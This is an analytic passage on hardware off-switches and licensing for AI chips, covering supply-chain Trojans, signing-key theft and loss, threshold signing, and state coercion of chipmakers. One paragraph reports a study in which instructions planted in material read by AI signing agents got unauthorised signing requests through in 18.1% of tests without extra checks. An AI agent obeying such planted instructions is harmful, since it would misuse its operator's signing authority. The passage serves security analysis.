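Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If every test were perfect, this would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices and would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000, but it would have only a 0.1% chance of detecting a single altered device. Sampling is therefore a much better defence against bulk unlocking than against the theft of one model.

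Another proposal is to give each customer a random selection of chips, which is cheap and may be as useful as imaging. If 1% of chips were altered and an attacker couldn't choose which ones to buy, getting 10,000 altered chips would mean buying about a million chips for $31 billion. Random delivery does little against sabotage, because an attacker who wants to harm honest owners doesn't need to receive the altered chips.

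### When several suppliers work together

How well inspection works also depends on who selects which chips are tested. If the foundry and the testing company cooperate, the tester can leave the altered chips out of the sample.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), proposes a way to compare combinations of colluding parties. Its analysis of hardware Trojans covers the designer, the integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) and the manufacturer. The threat scores 10 out of 10 if all three collude, 8 if the manufacturer is honest and 6 if the designer is honest.

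A dishonest designer is more dangerous than a dishonest manufacturer. Designers know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testing will almost never set off, while a manufacturer has to add parts to a finished layout, where they are easier to find. The scores rank the combinations but don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The ranking still helps correct for research that concentrates on foundries, including the imaging studies.

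The paper also calls testing a critical stage, because a compromised tester would let altered chips onto the market. Rival parties could each draw a random sample from the finished chips. If three parties inspected 299 chips each, each would have the same 95% chance of detecting tampering as in the earlier example, without having to trust the others. The inspections would destroy 897 chips in total, worth about $28 million.

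To check the sampled chips, each party would need the layout file, which a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to give to foreign inspectors. Without it, they could only compare the sampled chips with one another and would miss a change made to every chip.

Aarne and Petrie propose further controls for factories that make guarantee processors. Inspectors from rival blocs would watch the production line, some machines would be unable to make any other design without authorisation, and chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites. These controls might also help if a government ordered a factory to alter the chips, as long as the foreign inspectors were still allowed in.

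### Open designs

An open design would let outsiders look for Trojans before manufacture, when imaging can't help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 report on guarantee processors, says the processors would have to be fully open source and auditable for all parties to trust them. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open projects for security hardware, as possible starting points.

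Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that someone will find a subtle weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, both of which were public. They propose that rival countries design the device together and justify every choice. They consider this especially important for the enclosure, because its security is harder to prove mathematically than a circuit's.

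Openness is also much more realistic for a small security chip than for an accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that open-source processors perform far worse than leading AI hardware. It adds that rival states could trust a data centre only if they had confidence in many suppliers, including Nvidia, the foundry TSMC, the memory maker Micron and Intel. Placing an open guarantee processor beside a closed accelerator would narrow the problem, provided that the accelerator could not bypass the processor to communicate.

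If rivals can't agree on one design, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A Trojan in one processor could not unlock the chip on its own, but either bloc could still abuse the restriction by altering its processor's output to lock the chip. The circuit that compares the outputs would also need an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They expect duplication to raise costs somewhat, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

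### Trusted factories and split manufacture

A government could insist on a factory it trusts, but few places can make leading chips. Trippel and colleagues cited an estimate that a leading-edge factory would cost $15 to $20 billion by 2020, a price they considered too high even for many states. Under a treaty, one side may also suspect the factory that the other trusts.

In split manufacture, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. Because the foundry never sees the complete circuit, it is harder for it to work out where a Trojan would be useful. Split manufacture would probably do little to hide Petrie's security blocks, because thousands of copies of the same small circuit would be easy to recognise. Varying their layout, which Petrie suggests as a protection against other flaws, would make them less obvious.

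A different division may suit AI chips better. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) accepts that the main processors may be untrustworthy and puts the security features in the interposer, which here means the base layer that connects several chips in one package, not the spying device from the memory attacks. A trusted factory could make this layer with an older process, and the layer would check the traffic between the chips. Leading accelerators already use such a layer to connect to their memory. The approach resembles a guarantee processor, and it is likewise unclear how much it would slow an accelerator.

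Neither arrangement protects against a Trojan in the design of the trusted part. The manufacturer's records can't reveal one either, because a chip made from an altered layout could still have perfect records. NIST is working on chip traceability, which Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026) describe in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* as following a chip from design to application. Good records would make it harder to swap chips or divert a shipment, and could help investigators find the source of a bad batch.

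The simplest measures may offer the best value against changes made between the designer and the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues recommend signing the layout file, limiting who can open it and logging every change, before anyone pays for imaging. The foundry can detect changes made in transit by checking the signature, though its own staff could still alter the file afterwards.

If a Trojan is discovered, a firmware update may sometimes work around it, but Nabeel and colleagues warn that once someone has permanently tampered with a chip's security features, the lost guarantees can't be restored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats untrusted suppliers as a severe problem because insecure chips might have to be replaced. Replacing a million chips would cost $31 billion at the price used above, and the first replacements would take at least the usual three months to manufacture.

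## What if the authorising keys are stolen, destroyed or hijacked?

Even a chip that was built as designed and never opened will run for anyone who can produce the right signature. A private key is a short number, usually 32 bytes for the elliptic-curve signatures in Petrie's main design, and one copy is enough to authorise every chip that accepts its signatures.

### Licence keys and firmware keys

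Two kinds of key can undo a restriction. The authoriser's licence key controls which chips may run and for how long, and the manufacturer's firmware key controls what code a chip will run at startup. In Petrie's firmware licence, that code includes the regulator's public key, so whoever holds the firmware key can remove the licence check or replace the public key with their own.

Someone with the firmware key can do less to a chip that uses security blocks. Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrusted, including the firmware that collects nonces and delivers licences. Altered firmware could stop the chip by withholding licences, but couldn't unlock it.

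| Design | What a stolen licence key allows | What a stolen firmware key allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware licence | Unlocking chips until they receive firmware with a new public key | Removing the check, or stopping chips |
| Security blocks | Unlocking chips for as long as they last | Stopping chips only |
| Guarantee processor | Unlocking devices, if the rules require licences | Rewriting the rules |

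A licence only adds to a chip's allowance, so a stolen licence key is mainly useful for unlocking chips. The firmware licence is an exception because its serial numbers can only go up, so a forged licence with a very high number would make a chip reject every genuine one afterwards. Designers could prevent this by limiting how far the number may jump.

Nvidia once accidentally undid one of its own restrictions. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that halved its speed at mining Ethereum. A month later Nvidia gave developers and testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter, as Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date.

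Aarne and Petrie would give each version of a guarantee processor's firmware a limited lifetime, perhaps three months. A faulty release would then expire unless the approvers extended it. But this adds a second way to lock every device, because it would happen if the approvers missed a renewal.

### Theft, deletion and loss of communication

Petrie's analysis of the systems outside the chip covers three failures. A thief could copy the licence key and issue unlimited valid licences, someone could destroy every copy of the key, or chips could be unable to reach the authoriser even though the key is safe.

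If the licence key were destroyed, chips would run until they used up their remaining allowance and then stop for good, because only the lost private key matches the public key in their wiring. The firmware licence is easier to restore, since the manufacturer could sign new firmware containing a new public key. The wiring protects security blocks from a stolen firmware key, but it also makes the loss of the licence key permanent.

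To protect against deletion, Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups in different places, with strict physical access controls. However, each extra backup gives thieves another chance to steal the keys. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of being lost, keeping three copies cuts the chance of losing them all to 0.1% but raises the chance that at least one is stolen to 27%. Encrypting the backups helps, though someone then has to guard the decryption key.

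If communication fails for longer than the licences last, Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. Couriers are realistic because the data would fit on a pocket-sized drive. The 128-bit nonces for 10,000 blocks take up 160 kilobytes per chip (Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes would fit only about 600 blocks). A data centre with 100,000 chips would therefore send out 16 gigabytes and, at 64 bytes per signature, get back 64 gigabytes.

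However, long licences don't help after a power cut, because security blocks start up with no allowance. An owner who loses power and communication together has no working chips until a courier returns. With the firmware licence, owners could avoid this by storing unused licences for a restart. But they could also stockpile licences to keep their chips running after the regulator stops issuing new ones, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that earlier licences have been used up.

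### Keys that have already leaked

Most of the documented leaks involve personal computers and ordinary servers. Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's start-up firmware using a key whose fingerprint the manufacturer fuses into the hardware. Secure Boot, which is controlled by a master key called the platform key, then checks the first programs of the operating system. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of Boot Guard keys. *PKfail* (2024), an earlier report by their company, Binarly, covers platform keys meant only for testing that ended up in finished products.

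| Leak | What got out | How long it stayed usable | Could anyone revoke it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, February 2022 | Two certificates for signing Windows software | Both had expired by 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers in 2022 | Yes, through Microsoft's blocklist |
| LC/FC, a maker of Lenovo computers, October 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one other, affecting 47 products | As long as the hardware trusts them | Not easily, because of the fused fingerprint |
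| MSI, April 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys affecting 116 products, and 27 firmware-signing keys affecting 57 | The same for the Boot Guard keys | Not easily for the Boot Guard keys |
| PKfail, disclosed July 2024 | The private half of a test platform key | Firmware with such test keys appeared from 2012 to 2024 | Yes, one device at a time |

The Nvidia theft had the motive closest to that of an attack on a restricted AI chip. The thieves, a group called Lapsus$, threatened to publish company data unless Nvidia removed the mining limiter from its RTX 30 cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. Nvidia refused. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reported that criminals were using the stolen certificates to sign malware within days of the leak. The certificates were for Windows software, so nobody could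 use them to sign GPU firmware.

PKfail involved much more carelessness. The test keys carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", yet Binarly found them in more than 10% of the firmware it scanned, across almost 900 kinds of device. Someone had posted one private key on a public website in a file with a four-character password. After Binarly disclosed the problem, the share of affected firmware fell sharply, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's releases.

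The Boot Guard leaks have been harder to repair. Some firmware released in 2025 still used leaked keys, because manufacturers can't easily change the fused fingerprint. Sony seems to have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes an alleged leak of start-up keys that Sony could replace only in consoles it hasn't made yet. Petrie's security blocks would also be hard to repair after a leak, because their public key is built into the wiring.

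Even the leaks that companies could repair offer little reassurance to a regulator, because the owners of those computers were potential victims who wanted the new key. The owner of a smuggled chip would want to keep the old key, so revocation would work only if the chip stopped working without an update.

A key can also be compromised without being leaked. Matrosov and Pagani recount how Google's researchers found that AMD had protected its processor updates with an example key printed in a public US standard. The researchers could use that key to forge updates that the processors accepted.

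The risk for a careful authoriser is probably lower than this record suggests. Many PC suppliers share keys and firmware, whereas a licence key could stay with one organisation. The Boot Guard and PKfail keys leaked as ordinary files, in code collections, stolen archives and an update package. A hardware security module, the sealed device that banks use, would have prevented that kind of copying. Petrie recommends such modules to protect against both theft and deletion.

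### A safe key can still sign the wrong thing

A security module keeps the key inside but signs whatever an authorised computer sends it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines this problem in AI agents that sign software and documents. The module can't distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker planted in something the agent read. In 144 tests, planted instructions succeeded 18.1% of the time without extra checks and never with them. The checks compared each request with what the operator had approved beforehand and referred any that didn't match to a person.

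Software would have to make almost every licensing decision, because there would be too many requests for people to review. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed a new licence each day, the authoriser would have to sign 10 billion licences a day, or about 116,000 a second. Weekly licences would reduce this to about 16,500 a second. An intruder who controlled the approval software could obtain valid licences without stealing the key.

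A module could limit the damage by signing no more licences than the approved number of chips needs. It could not check which chips the licences were for, because the random nonces in Petrie's main design don't identify the chip. An approved owner could leave some chips idle and pass on nonces from smuggled ones instead. Petrie's counter-based blocks include their identity in each nonce, so the module could check that identity against a list of approved chips.

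### Splitting the key

Threshold signing requires a set number of separate key holders to cooperate to produce one valid signature. Each holder has a share of the private key, and the whole key never has to exist in one place. The result can be an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no extra circuitry to check it.

Suppose that five organisations hold shares, any three can sign, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one independently. The attacker needs at least three:

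- exactly three: 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.81%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five: 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.001%

The total is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a key held by one organisation.

Requiring more holders to combine their shares makes theft harder but lockout more likely. If each holder also has a 10% chance of losing its share or becoming permanently unreachable, the two risks are symmetrical.

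| Holders needed | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that the holders can't sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Petrie's 2024 paper mentions requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign. With six regulators, that means four, and with the same probabilities the risks would be about 0.13% for misuse and 1.6% for lockout.

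In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body for cryptography, held an election in which three trustees each had part of the key to the results. Counting the votes required all three parts, and one trustee lost his, so nobody could ever count them, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The association decided to vote again and require only two of the three parts. If each trustee has an independent 10% chance of losing their part, that change cuts the risk of lockout from 27% to 2.8%. The association could repeat its election, but the owner of a chip with a wired-in key can't start again.

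The 0.9% figure depends on the holders failing independently, but they might all buy the same model of security module, run the same software or answer to the same government. A 2% chance of one flaw exposing all five would raise the overall risk of misuse from 0.9% to 2.8%. Using different equipment and staff at each site would therefore help more than adding a sixth holder with the same module.

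The risk also grows over time. If each holder has a 10% risk of compromise per year and stolen shares stay useful, each has a 41% chance of being compromised within five years, and an attacker has about a 33% chance of collecting three shares. To reduce this risk, holders can periodically replace their shares with new ones for the same key. The public key in the chips stays the same, but the old shares become useless. If holders did this every year and removed any intruders, an attacker would need three shares in the same year, and the five-year risk would fall to about 4%.

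Cryptocurrency companies already use threshold signing to protect customers' funds, but its use for AI chips is much less developed. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must sign before a training run starts, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

### A separate key for each batch

Petrie also proposes using different licence keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split evenly among 100 keys, a thief who stole one key could unlock at most 10,000 chips. A smuggler with 10,000 chips drawn evenly from all the batches could use that key to unlock only about 100 of them. Unlike a higher threshold, this limits the damage from both theft and deletion.

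It also gives the authoriser more keys to protect. If each has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one of the 100 is 63%. The expected share of chips that stop is still 1%, but small failures in most years replace a rare failure of every chip. Among PC makers, Matrosov and Pagani found 154 distinct platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's. They note that a small set of keys is easier to protect, but a leak from a large set affects fewer devices.

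The benefit would disappear if all 100 keys were kept in the same building and a thief took them together. Manufacturing would also cost more, because every new key in the wiring requires at least one new mask. Storing the key in antifuses after manufacture would be cheaper, but Petrie rejects this for the main design because someone could then set the wrong key by accident or on purpose.

### Is the off-switch itself a target?

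Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in controls create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia published it in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company had an obvious commercial reason to reject such controls, but its objection still deserves an answer.

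Nvidia's example, the Clipper Chip, is a poor match for its main worry, which is that outsiders could take over a built-in control. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting officials obtain the keys. Its best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade that control by keeping the encryption while shutting the officials out.

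Telephone networks provide better examples. From August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They used functions that Ericsson had built into its exchanges for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the software for operating those functions, but the intruders activated them with their own software. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US telecom companies. The hackers copied call records and some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

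These cases support Nvidia's general point that outsiders can take over a control built for a few authorised users, even one that its owner never uses. They fit Petrie's off-switch less well, because a licence gives no access to the data on a chip, whereas a wiretap gives an intruder people's conversations. The off-switch also has no "off" command to hijack, so an attacker who wanted to stop chips would have to keep the authoriser from issuing licences until the existing allowances ran out.

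Keeping chips idle could be a profitable form of extortion. If owners expect four years of use from a million chips worth $31 billion, each idle day costs them about $21 million. A guarantee processor may be a more attractive target, because a hijacked update could change its rules. If updates could also change the list of approvers, a single bad update might permanently lock out the rightful ones.

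Aarne and Petrie answer this by setting a different threshold for each decision. All the approving states would have to sign a change of rules, but any one of them could sign an operating licence, so no single state could switch off another's devices. In the five-holder example, the licence threshold is the one-of-five rule, which has almost no risk of lockout but a 41% risk of misuse. That threshold makes more sense for licences than for rule changes because a wrongly issued licence expires, although a thief with one state's key could keep issuing new ones. Another safeguard would be to let devices always run small computations, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

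The proponents' other reply is to make licences last long enough for the authoriser to recover from an attack. If owners renewed a seven-day licence every day, they would always have at least six days left. Longer licences would protect owners better but weaken the restriction. On the figures used earlier, 10,000 chips can reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days, so a monthly licence would cover an entire forbidden training run. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about three days, so even a weekly licence would cover it. The danger comes mainly from owners who break the rules without moving their chips, because moving a chip cuts its power and clears its allowance.

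## Can a government force the manufacturer to open or alter the restriction?

A vault and careful approval checks can protect a signing key from thieves, but they don't help when a court or ministry orders the key's holder to sign. Every organisation that holds a key has staff and property in some country, and the government there can threaten the organisation with fines or its staff with prison.

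Such orders matter most when the restriction is supposed to bind that same government, or to reassure someone who distrusts it. A government that issues licences under its own domestic law can already let any chip run. But under a treaty, each side would worry that the other might secretly unlock its own chips. A foreign buyer worries instead that the manufacturer's government could order the buyer's chips switched off.

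### Five things a state could demand

| Demand | What the state would gain | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed firmware that lifts the restriction | Chips that run without permission | Useless against circuits that ignore firmware |
| Signing keys or design files | The power to sign in secret, or a head start in finding flaws | Design files alone can't produce a signature |
| Silence about a flaw | Time to use the flaw before anyone repairs it | Someone else may find and publish it |
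| A hidden function | A way into every device that contains it | Needs new chips, unless firmware can add it |
| Control of the company | Any of the above, from the inside | Other states control the company's sites abroad |

Handing over a key is a much bigger concession than signing one release. A company that receives a separate order for each release knows what it has signed and can challenge each order in court. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to surrender the private key that protected all its customers' traffic, because the FBI was investigating one customer. Lavabit's owner eventually gave up the key and closed the service. A chip manufacturer couldn't protect its customers by closing, because the chips would still accept signatures made with the surrendered key.

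A government could also stop a foreign customer's chips without using any hidden function. With Petrie's off-switch, it could order the authoriser to refuse to sign that customer's licences.

### Why the chip can't refuse

Suppose a government orders Nvidia to remove a firmware licence from chips already in use.

1. Nvidia's engineers delete the licence check and give the release a higher version number, so it passes the chip's protection against old versions.
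2. Nvidia signs the release, so secure boot accepts it.
3. Nvidia adds the release to its reference values for attestation, so the chips still appear to be running approved firmware.
4. The owners install it.

Nobody has opened a chip or stolen a key, so tamper sensors and security modules have nothing to detect.

The work is also cheap. When the FBI wanted software to help it unlock one iPhone in 2016, Apple estimated that writing it would take six to ten people two to four weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person per week, that is $120,000 to $400,000, compared with $100 million to develop the class break in the earlier example. Removing a licence check might take even less time, since Nvidia once accidentally released a driver that lacked part of its mining limiter.

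The fourth step makes a restriction much easier to loosen than to tighten, because owners who want unrestricted chips will install this release but may refuse one that adds a restriction.

Firmware that lifts the restriction on every chip could also leak to smugglers. The order to Apple allowed for software that would run only on one phone, and a chip manufacturer could tie firmware to particular chips in the same way. A leaked copy would then work only on those chips, but the government could still order firmware for more of them.

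Petrie's security blocks ignore firmware, so a state would have to pressure the authoriser instead. For a guarantee processor, it would need an order that applied to whoever approves rule changes.

### Which state has a hold on which part?

No single country controls every stage of a leading AI chip's life.

| Part | Main companies and states | What the state could obtain alone | What it could not obtain |
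| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design and firmware | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Signed firmware, keys, changes to future designs | Changes to the circuits of chips already made |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Altered chips in future batches, or a halt in production | The designer's signature |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | A halt in its own companies' supplies | Signed firmware or licences |
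| Equipment | ASML (Netherlands) | A halt in new machines, spare parts and servicing | Any change to finished chips |
| Place of use | The country where the data centre stands | The machines, and orders to local staff | Signed firmware or licences |

The United States has by far the strongest position, because it has authority over the companies that design the chips and sign the firmware. It could also change future circuits without Taiwan's help by ordering Nvidia to alter a design, since TSMC would manufacture the altered chip from Nvidia's files as usual. Taiwan has no comparable authority over firmware, although TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

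The Netherlands can slow the production of future chips but can't unlock existing ones. It also doesn't have sole control over ASML's sales, because US export controls already extend to the company's most advanced machines, as Ansari notes. A US defence bill published on 8 December 2026 would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

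The country where the chips are used can seize them and attack them in a laboratory, but it can't make Nvidia sign anything unless it has other leverage, such as control over Nvidia's access to its market. If an American company runs the data centre, the local government and the US government can both give the company orders, which may conflict.

This discussion covers American accelerators. China has its own designers, including Biren and Moore Threads, and a US order to Nvidia would not affect their chips. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, without which hardware restrictions would be impractical, is declining. Estimates Ansari cites suggest that the most useful mechanisms would take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and spread widely, and the concentration may not last much longer than that.

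### What happened when governments tried

No government is publicly known to have forced a manufacturer to lift a restriction on AI chips. The closest technical parallel is from February 2016, when a federal magistrate in California, at the FBI's request, ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing an iPhone's passcode. One of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino had used the phone. The iPhone would run the software only if Apple signed it, just as an accelerator runs only firmware its manufacturer has signed.

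Apple refused. In March the Justice Department withdrew its request because an outside party had found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The department had relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue supporting orders. A few weeks before the withdrawal, another magistrate had decided in a New York drug case that the act did not allow such a demand. It is therefore still unclear whether a US court could use the act to make Nvidia sign altered firmware, though Congress could pass a law explicitly allowing such orders.

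Britain already has a more explicit law. In January 2025 its government reportedly sent Apple a secret notice requiring access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users abroad. The law forbids companies to reveal such notices, and the public learned of this one from the press. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain in February and challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US intelligence chief said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new notice limited to British users. This case is also an analogy, since it concerned stored data rather than chips, but it suggests that a large company can resist by withdrawing a product and that another government's support helps.

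Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, put up no such resistance, because the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought it in 1970. The company sold weakened machines to dozens of governments, whose messages the two agencies could then read. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018, and journalists published the full story only in 2020. The case closely parallels a compromised restriction on AI chips, because the machines were security hardware with a hidden weakness. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, and the states that most need reassurance under an AI treaty may be just as unwilling to trust hardware from the other side.

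China's rules on software and hardware flaws, in force since September 2021, probably cover AI chips sold there. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, so the Chinese government may know about the flaw before a repair is ready. The rules also restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the manufacturer, but they don't require anyone to leave a flaw unrepaired. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had reported a serious flaw in widely used software to the developers without promptly telling the ministry.

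On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law, giving itself the power to block or reverse decisions by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company that makes basic components for cars and electronics. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The government never asked for altered chips, but the case shows that control of a company's headquarters may be of little use if another state controls a stage of production that the company can't replace.

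The US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic comes closest in motive, because the government wanted a company to lift limits on an AI product. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production. At the end of February, the government instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

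The limits in that dispute were set by terms of use rather than hardware, so the case provides no evidence about chip security. It does suggest that a government may prefer commercial pressure to a formal order. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its best chips in many countries, and a government could make those licences depend on the company's cooperation without going to court.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often governments make such demands, because they are mostly those in which somebody objected or talked. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades, and a company that quietly obeys a British notice leaves no public trace.

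### An order to add a mechanism: the Chip Security Act

Governments can also order manufacturers to add a control. The Chip Security Act would do this for AI chips exported from the United States, but the mechanisms it requires are much milder than an off-switch. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that the bill's House sponsor offered for the defence bill in June, lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of mechanism:

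- **Inspections.** Auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
- **Company attestations.** A US company, its subsidiary or another entity the department considers reliable periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. A US company must also show that it keeps continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal.
- **Location signals.** A trusted server carries out a location check on the chip.

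The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an owner might never have to run new code on the chip. The "attestation" here is a company's written statement, so it lacks the cryptographic protection of a report signed by the chip.

None of these options stops a chip from computing. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to the hardware for location checks, but this wording doesn't clearly ban a kill switch. The bill has become milder over time. The original version gave the department 180 days to require location checks, and the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year. CSIS describes an early version that would have required officials to study ways to throttle chips, but Huizenga's text no longer lists this as a subject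 to study.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an owner may have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal background, but the smuggling charges of March 2026 support the point, since the defendants allegedly used replica servers to deceive auditors.

The costs look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. CSIS puts the firmware for location checks at under $1 million, and a network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far more than the estimate Ansari cites, but spread over a million exported chips, even the highest figure is $12.50 per chip per year. These sums leave out the managers, auditors and lawyers exporters would need.

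#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate's version of the defence bill stalled in July, when a motion to advance it towards debate got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

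On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a new text of more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes "new requirements for businesses to track their chips", which is the act's main subject, though they don't name the act. They expected a House vote as early as that week. The requirements were therefore close to becoming law but still needed approval from both chambers and the president's signature.

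If the final law keeps the June timetable and takes effect in December 2026, the Commerce Department would report on possible mechanisms by July 2027, propose rules by September and require a mechanism by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. The department would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. This would be the first official estimate of F and c in the earlier formula, but it might not appear until the end of 2028.

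#### What Nvidia told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that rushed rules could damage trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have NIST and the industry evaluate the technology before imposing any requirement.

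Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. He said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the account.

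Other evidence supports Foster's account, making it plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already run on H100s. The industry is also less united than its associations suggest. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill, arguing that verified chips would win faster export approvals and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

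A mechanism that is easy to build may still be easy to defeat. Foster addresses the claim that location checks may be infeasible, but not the complaint that nobody has tested them against determined smugglers. CSIS notes that the 2025 bill did not specify how to verify a location after someone had compromised a trusted execution environment. TEE.fail and DDRop have since made that gap more serious.

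Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Such a law would create a true hardware-enforced restriction, along with keys that a later government could order someone to use differently.

### Nvidia's denial and China's suspicion

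The debate in Washington has already affected sales abroad. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons, but CSIS reports that it cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. The regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

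Nvidia denied the allegation and then published its general case against kill switches. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company argues that hackers might take over such a control and stresses how widely its GPUs are used, including in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It prefers software features that the owner controls to permanent hardware functions.

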